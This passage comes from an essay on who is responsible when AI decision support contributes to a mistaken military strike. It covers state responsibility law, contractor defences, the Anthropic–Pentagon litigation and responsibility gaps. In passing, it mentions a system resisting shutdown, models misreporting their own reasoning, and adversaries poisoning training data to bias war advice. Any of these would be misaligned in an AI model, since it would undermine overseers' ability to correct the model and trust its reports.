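Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, uses this point to decide whose conduct matters in law. An operator who uses image-recognition software while also looking at the scene has real control. The operator of an air defence system in automatic mode can abort an attack, but has little time and information. The people who chose to deploy that system and set its limits have more influence over the outcome. Decision-support systems fall in between. Their operators can reject a recommendation,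 but the software may work too fast and at too large a scale for them to assess it. The less they can assess it, the more weight Boutin gives to the conduct of the officials who adopted the system. Her examples of decision support concern targeting, and a minister deciding whether to start a war may have more time than an operator choosing targets. Her argument therefore applies more easily to the ministry's analysts than to the minister.

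Patrick Taylor Smith's *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) gives an example of important choices made long before combat. Smith, a philosopher who has taught military ethics to officers and midshipmen, was shown computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics. The simulations contain no civilians, yet their results indirectly influence doctrine and what the armed forces buy. Any one consultant's contribution to a later civilian death is too indirect for ordinary blame, while a new lieutenant in combat faces full blame. Smith finds this deeply unfair because the consultants have more time to think and often more power.

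His remedy adapts the political philosophy of John Rawls. Smith would have institutions assign responsibility under fair rules, rather than work out what each person deserves and build institutions to match. A person is responsible when a fair institution has made them so. He gives three reasons to start from institutions here. Individuals cannot gather and process enough information to prevent every wrongful attack by a complex system, so making them answer for everything would burden them unfairly. Institutions also influence what individuals can see and do, because a soldier who works with a drone perceives the battlefield partly through it. Finally, some of the values at stake are collective. Civilians need assurance that armed forces will restrain their power, and the good character of individual soldiers cannot provide it.

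Smith then distinguishes between ways of holding people to account, so that nobody has to be simply "responsible or not". A company might pay compensation, a commander might lose a promotion, and others might face prosecution or public criticism. To find fair rules for dividing these burdens, he uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. People who might turn out to be the lieutenant would not let the contractor and the defence minister escape, but they would not excuse the lieutenant either, since they might be held to account for the lieutenant's choices. Smith expects them to spread accountability up and down the chain, from the politicians who choose the war to the bureaucrats who write the training manual.

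Under his method, the minister in the invented strike might have to answer to parliament and perhaps resign, the ministry's testing chief might lose the post, and the state might have to pay the neighbour. Smith leaves the exact division open, and reasonable people behind the veil could disagree about it. He also wrote about weapons that attack without a further human decision, so his argument about unfair burdens is weaker for a minister who had time to ask questions. A more serious difficulty is that the people he puts behind the veil might occupy any position in the system that designs, oversees and uses the weapon, which leaves out the neighbour's soldiers. People who knew they would be inside the ministry, and never under its missiles, might agree on rules that are fair to one another but too lenient towards all of them.

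### When a state answers for its officials and contractors

International law already assigns responsibility to an institution, namely the state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in the 59 articles of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Lawyers widely regard the articles, though not a treaty, as a statement of customary law, which binds states without their signing anything. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

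In the invented case, the conduct is easy to attribute to the state. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and this covers the minister, the analysts and the pilots. Under Article 7, the state is still responsible when its organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by showing that an analyst broke the rules for checking alarms.

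A contractor's conduct is attributed to the state under Article 5 if the law empowers the contractor to exercise governmental authority and it was doing so at the time. Article 8 applies if the contractor acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A company that only sold the software probably fits neither article. That matters little when officials relied on the software and a minister gave the order, because their conduct is attributable to the state anyway. Neither article settles whether the company can be sued or has a contractor's immunity.

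Attribution can be much harder when a state works through armed groups abroad. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian journal, explains that the International Court of Justice asks whether the state had "effective control" of the conduct, while the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted looser "overall control". It predicts that opaque AI will make it extremely hard to prove that a state directed an attack. This problem should not arise when a government openly orders its own air force to strike.

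Lawyers disagree about what makes a state responsible for an AI system's output. Boutin argues that only human conduct can do so, and that the conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach. When the operator had no real control, she locates that conduct in the decision to adopt or deploy the system. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, denies that state responsibility depends on proving such a causal link. For her, it is enough that a commander, who is an organ of the state, wrongly put the weapon into use. If fully autonomous weapons ever exist, Pacholska would let the law treat them as the state's agents, partly to spare commanders who had done nothing unreasonable. Boutin worries that this would support the idea that machines have moral agency. Both conclude that the state can be responsible for present military AI, and in the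 invented case the minister's order is the human conduct that either theory requires.

In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) declined to adopt a general requirement of intention or negligence. Whether a breach requires either depends on the obligation. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, while a state breaches a treaty duty to pass a law simply by not passing it. The Commission treated damage the same way, so a state can breach some duties before anyone is hurt.

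Boutin builds on this to argue for what she calls compliance by design. States must respect the law of war and human rights when they develop or buy a system, as well as when they use it. She takes these duties to require a state to test what it buys, seek information from the supplier and abandon a system that cannot be made to comply. She says "wilful blindness" is no excuse. One of the rules she relies on requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them. A government could object that a warning system for the cabinet is neither. The duties she describes therefore apply more clearly to targeting software than to software that advises on whether to go to war.

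A responsible state must stop any continuing wrong, offer guarantees against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or apology. The invented state cannot restore the dead soldiers, so it would owe money and probably an apology. A useful guarantee might be to withdraw the warning system until the ministry had tested it against past exercises. Under Article 39, the compensation could be lower if the neighbour's negligence had contributed to its injury, perhaps by breaking an agreement to announce large exercises.

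### Pleading that the machine made an honest mistake

The hypothetical government would surely say that it honestly believed an invasion had begun. Whether that belief would be a defence is unsettled, with respectable arguments on both sides.

On the strict view, a state that uses force in self-defence takes the risk of being wrong. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and in the invented case none did. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in a legal guide to cyber operations from a NATO-accredited research centre, supports this view. It notes that mistake is not on the Commission's list of circumstances that excuse a wrongful act. The list does include force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to obey the law. But a false alarm does not make it impossible to refrain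 from a strike. A state also cannot rely on force majeure if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk.

Ashley Deeks favours the more lenient view, that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake breaks no rule. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively defended a narrow version, for defensive reactions with no time to deliberate. A little state practice supports it. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. It later paid the victims' families without admitting liability.

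Rules on targeting give the lenient view only indirect support. Pacholska imagines villagers fleeing an attack at night, who carry machetes for protection and approach a military base. An AI system flags them as a threat, human sentries agree, and the commander opens fire. If the commander took every feasible precaution, she argues, the mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians, and it makes no legal difference whether the bad information came from software or sentries. Her argument relies partly on the idea that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, but the Charter's ban on force does not use that wording. A government also should not assume that everything it calls a mistake is innocent. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find that some such incidents are criminally culpable, and that the law holds states as well as individuals responsible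 for preventing some of them.

The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) bears on this only indirectly. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, and the United States destroyed more platforms. It told the Court that it had acted in self-defence.

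The Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and that the evidence was insufficient. The main evidence that Iran had laid the mine was that other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both sides in the war were laying mines. It also found that the attacks on the platforms were not a necessary response to either incident. Iran still received no reparation, because the Court could rule only on a 1955 treaty protecting commerce between the two countries, and the platforms were not supplying any such commerce when they were hit.

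The United States had argued that Iran attacked it, not that it had made a reasonable mistake, so the judgment does not settle whether an honest mistake excuses a state. But if serial numbers from real mines were not enough evidence, a score from an AI model that nobody can explain seems unlikely to be. The standard of proof is less clear. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds that an implicit standard was emerging up to *Oil Platforms*, but that a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda made the matter uncertain again.

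Opacity can therefore harm whichever side has the burden of proof. It makes it harder for a victim to show that a foreign government secretly controlled an armed group, and harder for a government to justify its own strike when the software it used is secret or complex. A state that wants to plead self-defence has good reason to buy systems whose outputs it can explain and to keep records it is willing to show a court.

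Even under the lenient standard, the invented ministry would probably lose. A reasonable government would have tested the system on exercises as well as invasions, asked what the 90% measured and shown the minister the analyst's dissent. If only the minister's beliefs that night counted, a government could gain legal protection by buying software that gives confident alarms and omits doubts. The test of reasonableness therefore has to include how the ministry built, tested and used the system. Better software may also raise the standard. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points out that AI tools can model how damage might spread through electricity, water and telecommunications networks. A state with such a tool would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

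If a court did excuse the mistake, Article 27 would leave open whether the state still owed compensation for material loss. Boutin also raises the possibility of strict liability, under which a state would pay for harm from military AI however careful it had been. States would have to agree on new rules to create it, but people injured by a reasonable mistake would then at least not have to bear the loss themselves.

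### Objections to holding an organisation responsible

Critics have long objected that corporations cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and the same is true of a ministry. If blame is meant to make a wrongdoer suffer, ministries are poor targets for it, and List and Pettit's account of agency does not change that. But blaming a wrongdoer also means demanding an explanation, an apology and a change of conduct, and a ministry can provide all of these through its officials. French went further, arguing that an organisation that causes harm unintentionally and then refuses to change its conduct can be blamed for the original harm as if it had intended it. On that principle, a ministry that kept the same alarm settings after the strike would be more to blame for the strike.

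Citizens may also pay for a decision they opposed or never knew about. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission awarded about $52 billion for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Iraq paid the last of it from oil revenue in 2022, almost two decades after Saddam Hussein lost power. Many of the Iraqis who bore the cost had not been born when he invaded. The best reply is that paying compensation is not an admission of personal guilt, and that somebody has to bear the loss, which taxpayers can spread more widely than a bereaved family can. This reply is more persuasive in a democracy, where citizens can remove a government and share in the benefits of its defence policy, than under a dictatorship. Compensation also gives the ministry little reason to improve if the treasury pays and the defence budget stays the same.

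The remaining worry is that leaders will hide behind the organisation. French and Patricia Werhane defended a theory on which some corporate responsibility cannot be passed to individuals even in principle. According to Garrett (1989), the theory appeals to a company's critics because it gives them a target for their outrage, and to its defenders because it lets them insist that the managers are innocent. The same arrangement would suit many governments, and Dennis Thompson argues for personal responsibility partly to oppose it.

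Holding the institution responsible does not require excusing the individuals within it. Under Article 58, the rules on state responsibility do not affect individual responsibility, including any criminal liability of commanders, and Boutin treats state and individual responsibility as operating together. List and Pettit also hold that people remain responsible for what they contribute to a group's actions and for how they design the group. Even if some of the blame belongs only to the ministry, an inquiry can still ask who refused to pay for testing, who removed the dissent from the note and who gave the analysts so little time.

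## The view that the algorithm or its makers are responsible

People who say "the algorithm did it" may be blaming the machine or the people who made it. In the invented case, they could mean that the warning system itself deserves blame for the false alarm and the incomplete note. They could also be blaming the company that trained the system, or the specialists who integrated it into the ministry. The makers could be at fault even if blaming a machine makes no sense, so each claim needs its own argument.

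### Could an AI system be responsible?

The best argument that an algorithm could be responsible starts from organisations. In a 2021 article, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List points out that corporations and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives. He and Philip Pettit hold that an organisation can be blamed if it faces a moral choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. None of these conditions requires a body or feelings. If a machine met them through its design, anyone who blames ministries but not machines would have to explain the difference. List tentatively concludes that some AI systems might qualify as responsible moral agents, with limited rights and legal personhood.

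The invented warning system does not meet the condition of judgment. A modern language model is a harder case, because it can discuss whether a strike is necessary and decline to recommend one. But it would not have controlled the strike, because the minister gave the order. Under List's conditions, a decision-support system could be responsible at most for its advice, as a human adviser is.

List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone has agreed to take on the liability. The liability arrangement resembles Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, and it works whether or not a machine can deserve blame.

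Legal personality does not depend on moral agency. Companies can own property and owe damages whether or not they have a conscience. In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could serve as the trustee of a fund, and suggested that insurance could cover the losses if it failed in its duties. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Victims might then collect from the machine's assets or insurance without proving which engineer or officer made the mistake. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not take it up. The Parliament's resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which could pay victims just as well without making the machine a legal person.

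### What a highly capable system would still lack

Erskine and Miller hold that language models do not deliberate, however much their output resembles deliberation, but this is contested. Current models work through long problems in steps, notice mistakes and change their conclusions, which counts as deliberation if the word describes only what a system does. If deliberation also requires understanding or caring about the outcome, philosophers have not settled whether any machine deliberates. A model's own account of its thinking is poor evidence either way. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes cases in which a language model's explanation of its reasoning did not match the reasoning it had used. But people also misdescribe their reasoning and still deliberate, so these cases do not show that language models never deliberate.

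The case against holding machines responsible is stronger if it doesn't depend on this dispute. Even a future system that reasoned about war better than any cabinet would be hard to sanction. A court could order the ministry to switch it off, and a system with goals of its own might even try to avoid that. But the penalty would fall largely on the ministry, which would lose its tool. It is also unclear what the court would be punishing, since thousands of copies of a model may run at once and the version that raised the alarm may no longer be in use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), engineers can't update Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, as they would ordinary software, and have to train a new model to replace it.

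Lawmakers could treat successive AI models as one continuing body, as the law already treats a ministry whose staff change. But retraining a faulty system would usually be simpler than punishing it in the hope that it reforms. An apology from a model would also be weak evidence that it had changed, since engineers can train models to express regret.

The system also could not answer to the public as a minister does. It might explain a decision more fully and patiently than the minister, and a parliamentary committee could learn a lot by questioning it, but it would appear only as a witness. Nobody in Bovens's chain of delegation, from voters down to officials, gave the warning system authority over war. It has no office to lose, the ministry decides whether it may speak, and the company trained the values it reasons with. Greater intelligence would not change any of this, although new laws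 could.

Lawmakers have a good reason not to make machines legally responsible, because officials could use them as an excuse. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that giving software legal personality could shield the people behind it from liability. Among other precedents, they cited the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to steady the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that creditors could not recover the debts from the member states, because the Council was a separate legal person. A government that could assign responsibility for a mistaken war to software would have a similar shield.

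List could reply that blaming a machine need not excuse a minister, just as blaming a company does not excuse its directors. That is right in principle, but it depends on courts and parliaments being willing to pursue both the minister and the machine, and the machine would be the easier target because it has no political allies.

### What developers, integrators and users control

The makers are people and companies, so the claim that they are responsible doesn't depend on this philosophy, but it is hard to work out which of them controlled what. Müller and colleagues distinguish three groups around an AI system that informs decisions about war. Developers build the system, choose its training data and run the early tests. Users, who include politicians, commanders and their advisers, decide what to ask it and whether to act on the answer. Integrators fit the system into an existing organisation.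 They may be project managers, interface designers, lawyers or engineers, and some are outside consultants. In the invented ministry, integrators probably designed the briefing note, and would have decided whether it had room for an analyst's dissent and how to explain the 90%.

People tend to notice integrators only when they are missing. Müller and colleagues cite the senior US officials who used Signal, a public messaging app, to discuss an upcoming military operation in Yemen. An automatic contact suggestion had saved a journalist's number under an official's name, so the journalist joined the group and read everything without anyone breaking the encryption. A trained integrator would have asked beforehand whether a personal phone that updates its own address book was suitable for such a discussion.

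Integrating AI into decisions to start a war is harder than integrating a secure messaging system, because failures are less obvious. Someone who sends a secret message knows what success is, and may learn of a failure when the enemy acts on the message. After a pre-emptive strike, nobody can know what would have happened without it. In the invented case, the ministry did learn of its mistake, because the troops turned out to be on exercise. If the same alarm had led it to attack a force that was threatening to invade but never would have, it might have recorded the strike as a success. Developers also have few past decisions to train the AI on, since a war may involve thousands of decisions to strike but only one decision to start it, often against a new enemy.

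Müller and colleagues list ten areas that integrators should cover, from the initial decision to build a system to emergency planning. They apply the list to a hypothetical government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model. The integrator would first ask whether anyone should use the model for this purpose. If the project went ahead, the integrator would investigate the training data, which an adversary might have poisoned by filling web pages with advice never to attack a certain country. The integrator would also log the model's inputs and outputs, tell users where it fails, require several independent human checks before an attack, and keep a way to shut the system down. Finally, the integrator would advise the government to have a restitution policy ready in case it attacked someone without good reason. These duties are sensible, but a hypothetical example can't show that they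 would prevent a bad decision.

Integrators may also lack the power to carry out their responsibilities. Their users are unusually powerful and could overrule them, dismiss an outside consultant or secretly use the public version of a model if the approved one is too restrictive. Fear of this can keep integrators silent about risks. Under Porter and colleagues' test, it is fair to hold someone responsible for failing in a role only if the role is achievable. An integrator who warned the invented ministry about exercises and was ignored has done the job. One who noticed the problem and kept quiet shares the blame, as does the ministry if it made speaking up dangerous.

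### Suing the company

American courts have developed two protections for military contractors, so even a clearly careless company may not have to pay damages. These protections matter well beyond the United States because so many suppliers are American.

The government contractor defence comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash but drowned inside the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch would not open against the water pressure because it opened outwards. The Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.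 The Court reasoned that, without this defence, people could challenge the government's design choices by suing its suppliers, who would pass the cost back to the government.

These conditions are hard to apply to a learned model. A ministry can specify that a system should catch 90% of invasions, but nobody specifies the billions of numerical settings that the model acquires in training. It is unclear whether a performance target counts as a "reasonably precise" specification, and a company that sold the ministry an off-the-shelf, general-purpose model would have an even weaker claim to the defence. Its claim would be stronger if the harm came from an alarm level that the ministry had chosen. The duty to warn is the most useful condition for AI, because a company that knew its system mistook military exercises for invasions and did not tell the ministry would lose the defence.

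The other protection comes from a statute that lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence but excludes claims arising from the armed forces' "combatant activities" in time of war. The exclusion does not mention contractors, but courts have extended it to them. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued both the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* in 1992. The crew had decided to fire based on information from Aegis, so the case is unusually close to one about AI decision support. In 2009 another appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Saleh v. Titan* to contractors accused of abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, because they had worked within military operations under military command.

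Recent cases have weakened this protection. In November 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three former Abu Ghraib prisoners, 16 years after the case began. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor*, in which a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan accused Fluor of failing to supervise the bomber, who worked for one of its subcontractors. The Court let the claim go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged conduct.

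An AI company therefore can't safely assume that a war will protect it from liability for its own poor testing. It has a stronger defence when it followed the military's instructions, or when the harm came from the military's use of force, as in *Koohi*. The neighbour's bereaved families would face further obstacles, since American courts are reluctant to judge decisions about war. These rules only determine who can recover money, so a company that wins in court may still deserve blame.

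### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If suppliers share responsibility for how governments use their models, they might want a say in those uses. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War went to court after failing to agree on how much say a supplier should have. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance that AI would make possible.

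On 24 February 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the war secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps declare it essential to national security so that he could compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

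The government's supporters appeal to democracy, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that a company may decline government business but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, himself said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Having to call a company for permission would also make it hard for a commander to plan an operation. Emil Michael, a senior official, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in one meeting that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. However, the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

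Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell something for one purpose is different from commanding an army. The department could buy from other companies, and Amodei offered to help it switch. A supplier often knows better than its customer how a model fails, and *Boyle* already gives suppliers a reason to share such knowledge. This argument supports the limit on autonomous warfare better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but its objection to surveillance was partly that the law permits too much. A legislature has a better claim than a company to decide what the law should permit, though that does not oblige the company to take part in surveillance in the meantime.

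Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws. The California case concerned a law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and lacked a reasonable basis for the designation. The whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin set aside the designation and the ban on contractors, but stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

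The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the majority saw balancing the risks of new technology as the secretary's job and rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. At the hearing in May, one judge in the majority called the model "a fundamental black box" and the other worried about its unpredictability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Opacity, which critics usually cite as a reason to restrain governments that use AI, here helped a government justify excluding a supplier. Judge Lin had given Claude's opacity little weight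 because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argues, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal in the California case as still open in October. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it cannot enforce the much broader ban on its contractors.

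The rulings concern how the government treated one company and don't settle who should set limits on military AI. Congress could set them, and it is as much a part of the elected government as the president. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill contained language to stop the government from designating a domestic company as a risk because it declined contract terms. That would protect a supplier's freedom to refuse, but Congress would still have to decide which uses to forbid.

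Responsibility depends more on the undisputed facts about control than on which side wins. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officials ask it. The limits on use exist only in the contract, and the company has no technical means to enforce them. The department and its cloud providers also test each model before approving it. Anthropic is therefore responsible for how it trains a model, what it knows about the model's failures and what it tells the buyer, but it could hardly be blamed for one misleading briefing that it never saw. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers might have more control and therefore more responsibility. A government that insists on being allowed every lawful use takes on more of the responsibility, especially for uses the supplier warned against.

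### Depending on a supplier

Hegseth's two threats make sense together only if the government both distrusted Anthropic and needed it. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products, and Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work was still under way on 11 September. Meanwhile, in April, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency was beginning to deploy it. Outsiders can see little of such relationships. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) explains in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

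Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a supplier can influence military decisions without any formal authority or bad intent. Its usage rules may restrict what officials can ask, and an update may change what the model recommends. The supplier also has bargaining power because it could withdraw the service. Officials may be unable to find out why the model refused a request, and over time they may come to expect only what the model does well. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software that routes questions, applies rules, keeps logs and requires human approval, and treat each company's model as a replaceable part. Their test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

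The proposal is conceptual, and replacing a model is harder than it sounds. A new model makes different mistakes, so an alarm level that suited the old one may produce far more false alarms or miss real invasions. The hypothetical ministry would have to repeat its tests on past exercises each time it changed supplier. It would also need staff who understood the results, or it would have to rely on the new supplier to judge whether the model was safe.

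## The view that sometimes no one is fully responsible

After a mistaken strike, the minister may say that nobody could have checked the warning in time. The ministry may say that it tested the system properly, and the supplier that it had no control over a model running on the ministry's computers. Often at least one of these excuses is false. If all of them are true, and the machine can't deserve blame either, there is a responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but no one deserves it. Oimann (2023) distinguishes this from the problem of many hands in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons. With many hands, the organisation may still be to blame when no individual is.

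### The argument about machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that an operator who follows a machine's manual accepts responsibility for the results, because the manual describes what the machine will do. The manufacturer is responsible only if the machine does something else. A machine that learns disrupts this division of responsibility, because its behaviour depends partly on what happens to it after it leaves the factory. Suppose a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stuck, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The error is also not clearly a defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

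The weakest step in Matthias's argument is his treatment of statistics. He says that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But people are often to blame for taking a known risk. A driver who knows that the brakes fail on three journeys in a hundred can't excuse a crash by saying that nobody could have predicted when they would fail.

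In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If the programmers warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong targets, they have passed on that risk. They also can't control a machine that makes its own choices, any more than parents can control their grown-up children. The commander's orders influence those choices but don't determine them. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape adults' control but not mature enough to bear the blame.

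Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least an army owes its enemies and their families. He therefore concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society will not give up learning machines and must adapt its morality and law to them.

### From weapons to advice

An autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human decision, whereas a decision-support system gives its advice before one. A minister who orders a strike on that advice could have refused, and so had control over the killing even without control over the software. An argument that no one is fully responsible in such a case therefore has to rely on what people could not know.

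Sparrow saw that a version of the problem remains when humans make the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark approaching aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the marking is wrong. Matthias explains that checking may be impossible because the machine may have an "informational advantage" over the person supervising it. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, where there is no specialist to check each diagnosis.

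| | A weapon that chooses its own targets | A system that advises on war |
|---|---|---|
| What blame requires | Control over the machine and knowledge of what it will do | Knowledge that the advice is wrong, or fault for not knowing |
| Why the makers are not to blame | They could not predict or control what it learned | They also tested it carefully and disclosed its known faults |
| Why the person in charge is not to blame | The weapon chose the target after the last order | They gave the order but could not check the advice |
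| Why the machine is not to blame | Nobody can meaningfully punish it | Nobody can meaningfully punish it |

The argument works only if nobody was careless. Oimann calls such cases "hard cases", as opposed to easy ones in which someone uses a machine to commit a crime. The invented strike is not a hard case, because the ministry never tested the system on exercises and the minister never asked what the 90% meant. If the ministry had tested the system and the note had given the true rate of false alarms, the minister would have known that more than five alarms in six were false, and ordering a strike would have been reckless. When the event is rare, accurate information about a warning system may make it harder to excuse the official.

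A responsibility gap is more plausible if the system is very reliable. If 95 of every 100 alarms were genuine, other intelligence supported the latest one and the troops seemed to be hours from the border, a strike might be reasonable. If that alarm turned out to be one of the five false ones, perhaps nobody would deserve blame.

### Unpredictable brilliance

The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when people want a system's advice because they would not have thought of it themselves. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. His main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game shocked the experts watching. Fan Hui,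 the European champion, who was judging the match, thought the move was simply bad. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Later analysis suggested that the move had won the game. If AlphaGo had only recommended it, the experts would probably have rejected it.

AlphaGo found such moves partly by playing far more games against itself than any human could play. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from 4.9 million games against itself, without any human examples, and beat the original by 100 games to none. AlphaGo also maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one. Simpson finds similar surprises in military simulations. An AI pilot won a series of simulated dogfights 5–0, often by flying straight at its opponent to shoot. Human pilots avoid this manoeuvre, and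 their instructors forbid it in training.

He then imagines a commander whose system recommends sending a tank into a town where she would normally send infantry, because foot soldiers can easily destroy tanks in narrow streets. If she refuses, she can defend her decision by accepted military wisdom, but may give up a decisive advantage. If she agrees, she may lose the tank and its crew. She can't judge the recommendation by the usual principles, because it contradicts them. Simpson argues that she can only go by how reliable the system generally is, and that establishing this was mainly the job of those who tested and approved it.

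Simpson concludes that a commander who uses the system as instructed is not to blame for the results. Responsibility moves to the people and institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use. They may not deserve blame either, if the risks they accepted were proportionate to the good they expected. So someone is always responsible, in his view, but no one may be blameworthy. He applies this to ordinary recommendations as well as surprising ones, and it also means that the commander deserves no praise when things go well.

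Simpson holds that once an armed force knows that a system's recommendations serve the campaign better, commanders have a duty to follow them. From then on, a commander who rejects good advice may not have the excuse available to one who follows bad advice, even if accepted principles supported her decision.

His argument applies better to a whole plan than to the facts behind it. For example, the system might recommend the tank because it has detected few enemy foot soldiers in the streets, which a scout could check. The commander can check much less when the advice depends on an overall assessment that no one can break into parts, as in Go.

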